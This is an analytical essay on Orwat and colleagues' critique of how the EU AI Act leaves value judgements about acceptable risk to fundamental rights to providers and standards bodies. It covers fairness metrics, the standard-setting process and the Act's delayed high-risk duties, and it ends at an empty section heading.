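# Carsten Orwat and ITAS colleagues on the value judgements in the EU AI Act's regulation of risk

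## The article, the law it examines and the choice to regulate by risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), which the European Union adopted in June 2024, regulates AI systems according to the level of risk that lawmakers assign to them. It aims to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights guaranteed by the EU Charter and national constitutions, such as dignity, privacy and equal treatment. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when a regulator treats threats to these rights as risks. Somebody then has to make value judgements about what each right means in practice, which infringements count, and how much infringement the public must put up with. They mainly object that the Act leaves many of these judgements to companies and private standards bodies, which have no democratic mandate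 to make them.

Carsten Orwat, the lead author, works at ITAS, the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany. Technology assessment studies the social consequences of new technologies, usually to inform political decisions. Orwat's co-authors Jascha Bareis, Jutta Jahnel and Christian Wadephul work at the same institute, and Anja Folberth, also a co-author, is a political scientist at Heidelberg.

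### From the White Paper to the finished law

The argument predates the Act. In February 2020 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published a White Paper on AI and asked for comments. Orwat, Folberth and colleagues (2020) replied that June in *Risikoregulierung der KI* ("Risk Regulation of AI"). They compared AI with older fields of risk regulation, where officials can usually rely on natural science. Other researchers can retrace and dispute scientific findings, so the knowledge becomes more settled over time. With AI, the operators hold most of the knowledge about how often a system fails and how many people it affects. Testing can give others some of that knowledge, but it cannot provide a standard for judging the harm, because people interpret the underlying rights differently and argue about them.

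Orwat and his colleagues use the term "normative ambiguity" for disagreement about which values, concepts and priorities to use in judging a risk. The German right to informational self-determination, for example, can be read in more than one way. One reading is that it gives people control over their personal data, so an assessor would ask whether they can see, correct and delete it. Another is that it protects the free development of personality, so the assessor would also have to ask whether people avoid a service or hold back their opinions because they cannot tell what will happen to their data. A system might pass the first check and fail the second, and measuring the system further would not settle which check to use.

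Orwat and colleagues therefore concluded in 2020 that extensive political debate had to come before any risk regulation. They also thought the situation called for the precautionary principle, which means acting against a serious potential harm before science has established how likely it is. They warned that even a category called "not high risk" would leave the regulator with great uncertainty.

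In November 2022, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues applied the argument to the Commission's draft of the Act in a preprint, *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022). They asked who would make the value judgements under the draft. The draft had four tiers of risk and no separate rules for general-purpose models. For certain emotion-recognition systems, it required only disclosure that they were in use. Before the article appeared in August 2024, legislators had added a chapter on general-purpose models, obliged some users of AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights, and banned certain kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition.

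The thesis stayed almost the same through these changes, but one definition shifted. In 2022 Orwat and his colleagues counted "the striving for efficiency or innovation" among a democratic society's fundamental values. In 2024 their only example of such a value was the common good. The shift matters because giving up some protection for the sake of innovation is a conflict between two things that society prizes only if innovation is itself a fundamental value. Otherwise, it looks more like a concession to business.

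By June 2026, the Karlsruhe library's record for the article by Orwat and colleagues showed 24 citations in Scopus, 13 in Web of Science and 28 in Dimensions. These totals are weak evidence of influence because they do not separate works that take up the article's argument from works that cite it in passing.

### How the Act sorts AI systems

As adopted in 2024, the Act prohibits several practices, including some manipulative or deceptive techniques, some forms of social scoring and, under certain conditions, remote biometric systems such as facial recognition.

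The Act's next tier after the prohibitions is high-risk AI systems, which it permits only if they meet certain requirements. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. Others are used in areas listed in an annex to the Act, such as law enforcement. Most duties fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A provider must run a documented risk management system, manage the quality of its data, keep technical records and logs, and arrange for human oversight. Deployers, who use a system under their own authority for non-private purposes, have lighter duties. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published in July 2026, has postponed the high-risk duties.

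For chatbots and systems that generate synthetic content, the Act mainly requires transparency, so that people know they are dealing with AI or its output. It treats all other systems as minimal risk and imposes no binding duties on them, although companies may adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

General-purpose models fit badly into this scheme because one model can serve many tasks and be built into many other products. The Act has separate rules for them, with extra duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risks". It presumes such a risk when training a model took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic calculations. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

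The procedure for high-risk systems comes from EU product safety law. Before a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. Most providers carry out this check themselves, but in some cases it is done by a notified body, usually a private organisation officially authorised for the task. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, is presumed to have met the law, which makes the check easier. Where standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can adopt its own common specifications. A system that passes may carry the CE mark, also used on toys and lifts. The provider must then keep monitoring the system, and national market surveillance authorities can demand corrections or take it off the market.

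### The Commission's case

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft, sets out the reasoning behind this design. Officials compared five options. The two fairly modest ones were a voluntary label for trustworthy AI and separate laws for particular problems as they arose. Option 3 imposed mandatory requirements on high-risk AI only. Option 3+, which the Commission chose, added voluntary codes of conduct for other AI. Option 4 applied the mandatory requirements to all AI, whatever its risk.

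The first argument for option 3+ is that duties should match danger. A company whose software poses little threat to anyone should not have to document and test it as thoroughly as software that decides who goes to prison. The cost per system was moderate, at about €6,000 to €7,000, assuming that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. But the number of systems covered differs greatly between the options. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates that high-risk systems make up 5 to 15 per cent of all AI applications, and that compliance would cost between €100 million and €500 million in total by 2025. For the voluntary label, which had similar requirements, officials estimated a theoretical maximum of around €3 billion if every AI application took part.

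Regulators also have limited capacity. The Commission expected each member state to need between one and 25 full-time staff for supervision. That is too few to supervise every AI system in a country effectively, but it might be enough for a short list.

The European Commission's argument from innovation was partly about rights. It reasoned that heavy duties on harmless software could prevent the development of applications that help to protect people, such as tools for detecting bias. It also did not treat rights as negotiable once a system counted as high-risk. Officials gave the hypothetical example of recruitment software that would be profitable only if its provider did not have to stop it discriminating against women. In that case, they wrote, women's right to equal treatment prevails and society accepts the loss of business.

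Industry and public authorities supported limiting the mandatory requirements to high-risk AI, while citizens and civil society organisations were more likely to object.

### Is sorting by risk already a value judgement?

Orwat and colleagues start from the premise that the state has a duty to protect everyone's fundamental rights. A law that concentrates on high risks leaves lower risks largely unregulated, including some risks to those rights. The legislator has therefore accepted some infringement for the sake of innovation, efficiency or lighter administration. Protection is also unequal, because people exposed to a "non-high" risk get less of it than people exposed to a high one. They give the media sector as an example of a questionable omission from the high-risk areas.

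Commission officials acknowledged that risks "in reality are not binary" but run along a continuous scale, and they hoped that voluntary codes would reach the systems just below the high-risk threshold. Any threshold will misclassify some systems. A low one imposes needless costs on harmless systems, while a high one lets harmful systems escape the high-risk duties. Orwat and colleagues see the choice between these errors as a decision about whether to favour the people affected or the providers. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a provider whose system falls in a listed area can avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. In 2021 the Commission had considered letting every provider judge the risk of its own system, but rejected this in favour of a fixed list.

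Orwat and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that the European Commission rejected rules that would apply regardless of risk level, even though it thought they would enforce the law on fundamental rights more effectively. The Commission rated the two main options as follows, against the situation before the Act.

| Criterion | Option 3+ (duties for high-risk AI, voluntary codes for the rest) | Option 4 (the same duties for all AI) |
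|---|---|---|
| AI that is safe and respects rights | more effective | much more effective |
| Legal certainty | more effective | more effective |
| Enforcement of existing law on rights and safety | more effective | much more effective |
| Single market for trustworthy AI | much more effective | effective |
| Value for money | cost-effective | not cost-effective |
| Burden relative to the aims | proportionate | disproportionate |

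The charge is correct about enforcement. The Commission preferred the weaker instrument because the stronger one cost too much. It made a similar choice on conformity assessment. Officials judged that independent notified bodies would protect fundamental rights more effectively than internal checks, but still left most high-risk systems to internal checks.

But the charge needs qualifying, because the Commission did not simply admit to choosing the worse option for rights. Elsewhere in the same document, officials suggested that option 3+ might best protect all fundamental rights taken together, because option 4 would restrict the freedom to conduct a business and hold back beneficial software. This argument may be unconvincing, since it rests on a conjecture about products that nobody would build under option 4, with no estimate of how many there would be.

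The other qualification is that option 4 included only the duties from a rights-based approach, which gives people rights and operators duties whatever the level of risk. These duties were the technical requirements for high-risk systems, extended to all AI systems. Officials had already dropped "effective redress" and privacy from the list of requirements. The Commission therefore showed that extending product-style paperwork this widely would be expensive. It did not show the same for a short set of general principles backed by individual rights, which is closer to what Orwat and his colleagues have in mind. The European Parliament came nearer to that idea in June 2023, when its version of the Act included principles for all AI systems. The principles were dropped in the final negotiations, and Orwat and his colleagues doubt how much they would have achieved, since operators had only to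 make their "best effort".

Defenders of the Act can also answer that data protection and anti-discrimination rules still apply to systems outside the high-risk tier. Orwat and colleagues reply that these rules mostly help people who already know that something has gone wrong. People who cannot see why an algorithm turned them down, or that it treated others differently, will rarely complain. This is a good reply, and an awkward one for the Commission, which justified the Act partly by the opacity of AI decisions. If opacity makes existing law inadequate for high-risk systems, it also does so for systems just below the threshold. But the reply does not establish that a rights-based law would avoid the need to choose, because an authority with 25 staff would still have to decide which complaints to pursue.

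In *The Developing Law of AI*, the legal scholar Margot Kaminski makes a related criticism of risk regulation itself. She argues that it encourages people to improve a technology when they should first ask whether to use it at all. The Act's prohibitions partly address this criticism, but they could have been broader. The bans that the Commission considered and discarded in 2021 included complete ones on predictive policing and on AI that allocates social security benefits.

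### The opposite complaint: not risk-based enough

Martin Ebers, a professor of IT law at the University of Tartu, criticises the Act from the opposite position in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He thinks that regulating by risk is right but that the Act does it badly, regulating too much in some places and too little in others. He acknowledges support for the paper from CCIA Europe, a trade association of technology companies.

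His first objection is that people take risks to gain benefits, but the Act deals almost entirely with harms. His example is medicine, where some opaque systems, such as deep neural networks, can be more accurate than systems whose workings a doctor could follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the benefit outweighs the risk, but it is unclear whether the AI Act allows the same argument. The objection applies more to individual systems than to the law as a whole, because the Commission considered benefits when it compared its options and must consider them again if it adds to the high-risk list.

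He also finds the evidence thin. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and admitted that representative data on harms from AI were scarce. Parliament and Council later added prohibitions and high-risk areas with little or no explanation. He considers the resulting categories a political compromise and largely arbitrary. They are also closed, because the Act classifies systems in advance by type and sector, not by the danger in each case. A tool that only finds duplicates in a dataset can fall into a high-risk area because of the sector that uses it, and its provider then has to show that it qualifies for an exemption.

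On fundamental rights, however, Ebers is close to Orwat and his colleagues. He considers a risk-based approach "generally ill-suited" to protecting them, because an action either violates a right or does not, and because risk analysis covers society as a whole and can miss severe harm to one person. The Act gives individuals rights to lodge a complaint and to receive an explanation of certain decisions, but Ebers calls these rights rudimentary. His doubts about the risk-based approach are hard to reconcile with his view that the remedy is to apply it more faithfully.

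Both sides agree that politics shaped the tiers. Ebers considers this a defect that better data and a clear method could correct. Orwat and colleagues hold that data can show how often a system errs and against whom, but that deciding when the errors become unacceptable is a political choice, which should be made openly. The disagreement matters in practice for systems whose harms nobody has yet measured. Ebers wants sufficient evidence before a system goes on the high-risk list, whereas the precautionary principle, which the Karlsruhe group invoked in 2020, would favour listing it while the evidence is still incomplete.

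## Who decides which risks are acceptable

After a system is listed as high-risk, several bodies still decide in turn how much risk it may impose on people. For example, suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and scores job applicants, and employers interview only those with the highest scores.

### A recruitment tool's path through the Act

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, made the first decision by enacting the prohibitions and Annex III, the list of high-risk areas. The list includes software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The choice of which uses to ban and which to control therefore has democratic backing. Orwat and colleagues attribute the risk categories to the European Commission, which is only partly right. The Commission drafted the list and can amend it under Article 7, but it may add uses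 only within the areas already listed, and Parliament or the Council can block a change.

When amending the list, the Commission must consider criteria such as whether a use has already had an "adverse impact" on fundamental rights or raised "significant concerns". Orwat and colleagues object that the Act does not explain how to interpret either phrase.

The provider first decides whether to claim the Article 6(3) exemption from the high-risk duties. The provider of a tool that scores job applicants has almost no leeway in this decision, although Orwat and colleagues think the exemption gives providers considerable leeway. It covers limited roles, such as a narrow procedural task, and never applies to a system that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including their performance at work. A tool that scores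 applicants therefore remains high-risk, while a program that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt.

The provider then makes the most important decision, which is how much risk to accept. Article 9(5) requires it to reduce the risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act gives no figure for this, and Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider thus decides how often its tool may reject a suitable applicant and how hard to look for such errors, which a small test sample may miss. Even a low error rate can matter, because a tool that wrongly rejects 1 per cent of a million applicants shuts out 10,000 people.

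The provider of a recruitment tool carries out its own conformity assessment, and nobody outside the company has to approve the result. Orwat and colleagues include notified bodies among the private decision-makers, which is correct for some biometric systems but not for recruitment tools.

The provider must tell the employer, as the deployer, about the residual risk. Orwat and colleagues see two possible outcomes, both bad. An employer that understands the warning will treat applicants' rights as one factor in a purchase, while one that ignores or misunderstands it will unknowingly pass the risk on to applicants. In both cases, the employer may later face a discrimination claim over a product that carries a CE mark.

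Article 26 also requires employers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and appoint competent people to oversee it. Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a system. A supermarket chain can therefore use the tool to hire staff without making the assessment that a city council would have to make.

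Market surveillance authorities are the last to judge whether a risk is acceptable. They can act even against a system that meets every requirement if they find that it still endangers people's rights. This is a public check on the provider's judgement, but it usually comes after employers have started using the tool, and the authorities have no stated threshold to work from either.

Orwat and colleagues write that the Act assigns decisions about acceptable risk to private actors. This is somewhat misleading, because employers and software companies already made these decisions before the Act, with fewer duties to document them. Applicants can also still sue for discrimination. But the Act lets a provider put an official mark on a product after judging for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, which can give the impression that a public authority made that judgement.

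### How a court would weigh the same tool

When a fundamental right conflicts with another interest, EU courts apply a proportionality test to any restriction of that right. The restriction must have a basis in law and either serve the public interest or protect someone else's rights. It must be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work. It must also leave the essence of the right intact and not be excessive for what it achieves. Some rights, above all human dignity, cannot be balanced against other interests.

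Orwat and colleagues argue that a company weighs rights against its own profit. A court might ask whether an employer needs to rank job applicants automatically at all, if two more recruiters could read the applications. The system's provider has little reason to ask that, since the answer might be that nobody needs its product. Orwat and colleagues expect providers to improve a system until its risk falls to a level the providers chose themselves, and rarely to consider abandoning it.

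The contrast is a little too sharp. The EU Charter protects the freedom to conduct a business, so commercial interests count in court as well, and a company that fears lawsuits has a commercial reason to respect rights. But unlike a provider that writes its own risk assessment, a judge has no stake in the outcome, hears both sides and publishes reasons.

Orwat and his colleagues do not oppose all delegation. In 2020, they compared AI regulation with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which leaves companies to assess the risks of their own substances. They noted that REACH presupposes that risks can be assessed objectively, and that normative ambiguity prevents this for fundamental rights.

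The comparison with chemicals regulation supports a narrower conclusion than Orwat and his colleagues draw from it. Toxicologists can estimate how many workers a solvent will harm, but their estimates don't determine how much harm is acceptable. Under REACH, public authorities decide that when they restrict or ban a substance. This suggests that companies may be allowed to measure risks as long as a public body sets the limits.

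Defenders of the Act can reply that no legislature could set a limit for every use. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool for shortlisting warehouse staff may be far too high in one for shortlisting pilots, and either limit might soon be out of date. The Act leaves such detail to harmonised standards.

### Three objections to standards bodies

The European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards for high-risk systems. Their members are the national standards bodies of the EU countries and some neighbours. In 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21. Orwat and colleagues object that courts have too little control over such bodies, and that the people who write standards do not represent society and have little experience of interpreting fundamental rights.

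Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice weaken the objection about courts. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building materials in Ireland, the Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, so the Court can interpret it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case on access to toy safety standards, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards.

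As the European Commission reads them, the rulings help only once a standard is finished. In February 2026 it replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the EU's Official Journal publishes a reference to it. Until then the Commission sees no duty to disclose drafts or minutes, and it added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Parliament and member states can also lodge a formal objection to a standard, but only after publication, when the committee has already made its choices.

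The Commission has some control before then. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found several problems. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality management duties, partly because that standard uses "risk" in a different sense. It can refuse to publish a reference to any standard that falls short of the law, but it says it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the legislation.

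The objection about representation is hard to judge because nobody outside the committee can see who its members work for. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominated the work. The Commission replied that it had no official statistics. The online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. According to a questionnaire that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the total counts independents together with civil society, and independents may have clients, which is why the complainant had asked for consultants to declare theirs.

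Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups, and receive EU funding to take part in standard-setting, also follow the committee's work. The small business organisation leads the working group that is writing the risk-management standard, and the trade union organisation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The environmental organisation seems mainly to observe. The EU gives the consumer organisation about €1.37 million a year and the trade union organisation €366,000, but these sums have to cover every field of standardisation, not only AI.

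The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November with a finding of no maladministration. Two days later, the announcement *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) showed that she still wanted changes because she thought the public could see too little of the process.

Orwat and colleagues point out that the Commission itself acknowledged in 2021 that technical standards might not fully comply with EU law on data protection or non-discrimination. JTC 21 has since gained some of the expertise in rights that it lacked. Its participants now include Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, and 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online. Both can argue for a particular reading of the law, but the national standards bodies vote on the text.

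### What the risk-management standard leaves open

prEN 18228, the standard that matters most for residual risk, was still a draft in late 2026. The public consultation in Germany ended only on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider has to write a policy for choosing its criteria, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks, and compare the remaining risks with the criteria. An annex discusses how to set criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but it is only informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

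This procedure is less objective than the word "objective" suggests. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something. Such data could show that a recruitment tool wrongly rejects 4 per cent of suitable applicants, but not that 4 per cent is acceptable. The draft also tells providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, what people in the field currently accept as good practice. If every recruitment tool on the market makes similar errors, a provider could take that as a reason to accept its own.

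In 2024, Orwat and colleagues wrote that if the standards covered mainly procedures, providers and deployers would have to make the value judgements. The draft confirms their prediction, although it also makes their criticism of standards bodies less urgent. JTC 21 has left the companies that sell the tools to decide how much unfairness job applicants must accept.

The committee may have had little choice. The European Commission's checklist for reviewing standards includes the criteria that they should avoid interpreting legal requirements and should leave no room for arbitrary choices. It is difficult to meet both when the law requires a risk to be "acceptable", because defining the word means interpreting the law, and leaving it undefined gives the provider a wide choice.

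The Commission could settle the matter itself by adopting common specifications under Article 41. A public institution that answers to Parliament would then make the decision. In February 2026, the Commission had no plans to do this and was considering guidance instead, but it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory.

Time pressure has also reduced the value of public comment. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations announced that, as an exceptional measure, they can skip the final vote on an AI standard if the consultation on its draft goes well. They will then deal with the comments only in the next version. The Commission cites this consultation as the opportunity for any stakeholder to comment on a draft. A standard could therefore gain legal effect before the committee has responded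 to criticism of the draft.

### Why the duties start later

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 in the listed areas, including recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that EU law already regulates. But the standards were late. The draft standard on risk management is dated May 2026, so providers would have had about three months to prepare, without a finished text. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

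The Digital Omnibus on AI therefore moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and by these dates at the latest. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, so that further delays by a private committee would not automatically change when the law applied. Even so, job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection that legislators promised them in 2024.

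*La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the publication of the first harmonised standard for high-risk systems in the Official Journal on 19 October. The standard covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, not how much risk is acceptable.

Under the 2024 Act, providers that use the exemption in Article 6(3) must document their reasons and register the exempted system in an EU database. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would also have abolished this registration to reduce paperwork, but Parliament and the Council kept it. Without it, journalists and civil society groups would have had no public list of the systems that providers had judged harmless, and authorities would have found it harder to know which judgements to check.

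### What Orwat and his colleagues propose instead

Their main remedy is to make public decisions about the criteria before delegating assessments. In 2020, Orwat and colleagues recommended that regulators give no tasks to testing or certification bodies until the criteria had political legitimacy and outsiders could examine, contest and verify the assessments. They also recommended that people affected by AI help set the criteria. The 2024 article repeats the demand and notes that the Act gives the public no explicit right to be consulted. It leaves open whether the Commission's common specifications, guidelines and amendments could make up for this, because that depends on how democratically the Commission prepares them.

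They also wanted binding principles for all AI, not only high-risk systems. They based this on EU data protection law, which requires extra assessments for risky uses of data but also has principles that apply to every use. Such principles would still protect people if lawmakers had put a system in the wrong risk tier.

The most drastic proposal was a set of moratoria on AI that identifies people or infers their traits. The moratoria explicitly covered systems that judge whether someone suits a company, so the recruitment tool would have been suspended. They were to last until independent researchers had established the effects on fundamental rights, a public political process had weighed the benefits against the risks, and regulators could supervise systems that keep changing as they learn. Suspending the tool would also have a drawback for applicants, because employers would go back to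 human recruiters, who can discriminate too. Orwat and colleagues observe that nobody has fully proved automated decisions to be more accurate or objective than human ones. This lack of proof is a reason to test the tools, but it does not show that applicants would be better off without them.

These remedies are in tension with the rest of the argument. Orwat and his colleagues want legislators to set rules in advance. Court rulings take years, depend on somebody suing and do not always carry over to other cases, whereas legislation lets developers know beforehand what they may build. Yet they hold that the meaning of a right depends on its context. They doubt that anyone can write general rules for less discriminatory algorithms, and they criticise the Act for applying one framework to very different sectors. They also think the balance between rights has to be revised as AI becomes more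 capable. Rules that met all these demands would be so numerous and change so often that a parliament could hardly write them all.

In 2020 they suggested that, in areas that matter most for fundamental rights, the law could allow only criteria with a scientifically robust causal link to the thing being judged. This would ease the problem, because legislators could enact such a rule for recruitment without studying every job. It would stop a tool from marking applicants down for their postcode merely because people from that area had rarely been hired before. But somebody would still have to decide, for each kind of work, how many suitable applicants the tool may wrongly reject. The argument best supports giving that decision to a public body that has to consult the people affected.

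## Whether risks to fundamental rights can be measured

Somebody has to count the suitable applicants a recruitment tool rejects before anyone can decide how many such rejections are acceptable. Under Article 3(2) of the AI Act, a risk depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. This definition comes from technical risk analysis, where harm usually means injury or damage. The Act also applies it to fundamental rights, but neither the law nor the Commission's guidelines explain how to calculate the probability or severity of harm to, say, privacy.

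Orwat and his colleagues acknowledge the advantages of measuring risks. It lets a regulator set a limit, a provider compare two designs, and an inspector check whether a system has got worse since it went on sale. Article 9(8) requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand. The timing matters because a provider that chose its metric after seeing the results could pick the one that made its product look best. Measurement can also reveal discrimination that no rejected applicant could notice from a single decision, because the pattern may appear only across thousands.

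Courts measure rights too, up to a point. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, cite *Bindl v Commission*, in which an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Courts also must judge how serious an interference with a right is before deciding whether it is proportionate. But the €400 was compensation for a breach, and paying it did not entitle the Commission to commit another.

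Orwat and colleagues raise eight objections to measuring risks to fundamental rights. These amount to three complaints: numbers can hide value judgements, rights are too varied and interconnected to fit on one scale, and people tend to ignore whatever they have not measured.

### Choosing a fairness metric

The first complaint is easiest to see with fairness metrics, which compare an algorithm's decisions or errors across groups. In an invented example, a lender uses software to decide on loans for two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In group A, 800 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 500 would. In both groups, the software approves 90 per cent of the people who would repay and 20 per cent of those who would not.

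| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Approved, of those who would not repay | 20% | 20% |
| Approved, of all applicants | 76% | 55% |
| Repay, of those approved | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| People wrongly refused for each bad loan | 2 | 0.5 |

The software passes what computer scientists call the equalised odds test, because its error rates are the same for both groups. It fails demographic parity, which compares approval rates, because group B's rate is 21 percentage points lower. Yet approved borrowers from group B default more than three times as often as those from group A, which could look like leniency towards B. Group A also looks worse off in the last row, which corresponds to a metric called treatment equality. The lender turns away two reliable people in group A for every bad loan it makes there, but only one in group B for every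 two bad loans.

The conflict would remain even with better software. Equal error rates produce unequal approval rates as long as the groups differ in the share of people who would repay and the software approves reliable applicants more often than unreliable ones. Even flawless software would approve 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. To approve 76 per cent of group B, the lender would have to lend to 760 people when only 500 in the group would repay, so at least 260 would default.

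Choosing a metric is therefore a value judgement. Someone who thinks a loan should depend only on whether the applicant will repay it has reason to prefer equal error rates. A person who thinks group B repays less often because of past wage discrimination may want the approval rates to move closer together, but must then say who should bear the cost of the defaults, which would hurt some of the borrowers as well as the lender.

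Deciding how large a gap to tolerate is a separate judgement. Suppose a regulator chooses to compare approval rates and the lender keeps approving 76 per cent of group A. A permitted gap of 10 points would then mean at least 160 defaults in group B, and a gap of 2 points at least 240. The data show the minimum number of defaults under each limit, but not whether a smaller gap justifies more defaults. In reality the lender could not complete the table, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

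The right choice also varies with the setting. Orwat and colleagues point out that doctors usually worry more about missing a disease than about a false alarm, while in criminal law it is usually worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. They add that a metric can change how people think. If every developer tests for equalised odds, people in the industry may come to take "fair" to mean equal error rates.

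One of their objections goes too far. They argue that accepting a risk to rights for some percentage of the population means accepting that these people lack equal moral worth. But human recruiters and judges also make mistakes, and societies keep their courts knowing that they will convict some innocent people. Tolerating errors that nobody knows how to avoid is compatible with equal worth, provided the errors do not keep falling on the same groups and the victims can have them corrected. The objection is much stronger against errors that a provider could have avoided but found too expensive to fix.

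### Privacy and the common good

Privacy metrics show that a measurement can be accurate and still miss most of what a right protects. A dataset has k-anonymity if each person in it has the same identifying details, such as age and postcode, as at least k − 1 others, so nobody can single out one record by those details. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one person's data can change the result of an analysis, usually by adding random noise.

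Both metrics are about confidentiality. A recruitment tool trained on data that satisfy them could still infer from an applicant's writing how anxious or obedient she is. She would have no say in this profile and might not know it existed. The right to informational self-determination covers such cases, at least where courts read it as protecting the free development of personality. Orwat and colleagues therefore call it an inappropriate simplification to treat such metrics as measures of the right.

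Their broadest example is the common good, which includes public services and institutions, such as schools and health care, that everyone's freedom partly depends on. They admit that the concept is vague, but some of the harms they list under it are more definite. One is the chilling effect, when people avoid a service or a political discussion because they are unsure what happens to their data. Another is the distribution of risks, for example whether a bank saves money on staff while the errors fall on people who were already poor. They observe that the Act does not require anyone to consider either.

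Researchers could measure both harms with surveys and income data, but a provider testing one product before sale is unlikely to find them. People who have stayed away from a service do not appear in its records, and a family's total burden depends on every system used to assess it. Fairness metrics can similarly narrow developers' attention to the training data and the algorithm, although bias can also arise when staff act on the output. Developers who rely on these metrics also take for granted that the system will be used at all.

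### Several rights on one scale

Most systems affect several rights at once, so assessors who want a single score must decide how much each right counts. Orwat and colleagues object that many rights have no common unit, and that some, above all human dignity, allow no trade-offs. Rights also depend on one another. Data protection helps prevent discrimination, for instance, so an assessor who scores the two separately may miss how harm to one leads to harm to the other.

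The Canadian government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool is an example of how scoring risks to fundamental rights can go wrong. Mantelero, a law professor in Turin, examined its scoring in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024). Fundamental rights, even on the broadest reading, can contribute at most 20 of the 126 points for raw impact, while data management accounts for 44. If a project earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation measures, the tool cuts its impact score by 15 per cent. Mantelero found no evidence for either percentage.

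He also rejects composite scores on legal grounds. Protecting personal data well does not make a discriminatory credit-scoring system acceptable. He agrees with the Karlsruhe group on this, but he does not conclude that assessors should give up on grading risks.

### Are chemicals different?

Orwat and his colleagues contrast AI's risks to fundamental rights with risks in fields such as workplace safety, where officials can use dose-response data showing how much harm each level of exposure causes. They argue that research may reveal what makes an algorithm discriminate, but it cannot set a threshold for acceptable discrimination.

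But research cannot set one for chemicals either, as REACH shows. British safety law makes the necessary value judgement openly by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is usually interpreted to mean that a business must keep reducing a risk until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Toxicologists cannot determine by measurement when that point is reached.

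*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) recommends similar reasoning for AI. The Commission's draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The paper considers this unworkable, partly because a duty with no clear end encourages providers to stop wherever it suits them. It proposes a standard of reasonableness instead, meaning a transparent judgement about the costs and benefits of further measures.

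Chemicals and rights therefore differ only in degree when a regulator has to decide how much harm to accept. But some substances do no detectable harm below a certain dose, so a regulator can set the limit there without deciding how many people to injure. In a recruitment tool, however, any error rate above zero means that somebody loses a chance of a job.

The more important difference is over what to count. People who argue about a solvent limit mostly agree that a death or a tumour is a harm. In the lending example, two people could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about which row shows the unfairness. Safety regulators face a milder version of this problem when they compare a death with a lifelong illness, but they can usually let scientists estimate the harm before politicians decide whether to accept it. With rights, estimating the harm already involves part of the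 political decision. Article 7 raises the same difficulty. The Commission may add a use to the high-risk list only if its risk is at least equivalent to that of uses already there, but the Act gives no method for comparing them.

### Grades instead of numbers

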